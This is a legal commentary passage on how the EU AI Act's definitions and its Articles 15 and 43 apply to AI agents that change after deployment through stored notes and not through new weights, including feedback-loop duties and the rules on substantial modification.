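The law so far deals more with systems that learn after release than with how they learn. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other features, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An introductory recital describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Neither passage mentions weights, so an agent with a fixed network and a growing memory can fall within the definition. The definition also does not require a system to adapt.

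Article 15 sets the more specific duty, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. An agent that writes notes and later retrieves them fits the description of a feedback loop well, because its outputs become its inputs.

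It is less certain whether an agent that learns from stored experience "continues to learn" in the legal sense, because the Act does not define the phrase. The better reading is that Article 15 covers such agents if they are high-risk. If the provision's concern is that a system's mistakes feed back into its later decisions, it makes no difference whether this happens through weights or a file. But the text does not settle the question, and a provider could argue that the phrase refers to further training and that a model with fixed weights has stopped learning. In either case, a developer whose agent falls outside the high-risk categories has no duty under this provision.

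The Act also sets out when a changed system needs a new assessment. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes in a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them in advance. This suits a system whose learning stays within known limits, such as a counter with a cap. For an agent that learns from its own notes, a provider can document in advance how the agent writes and retrieves them, but not what they will contain.
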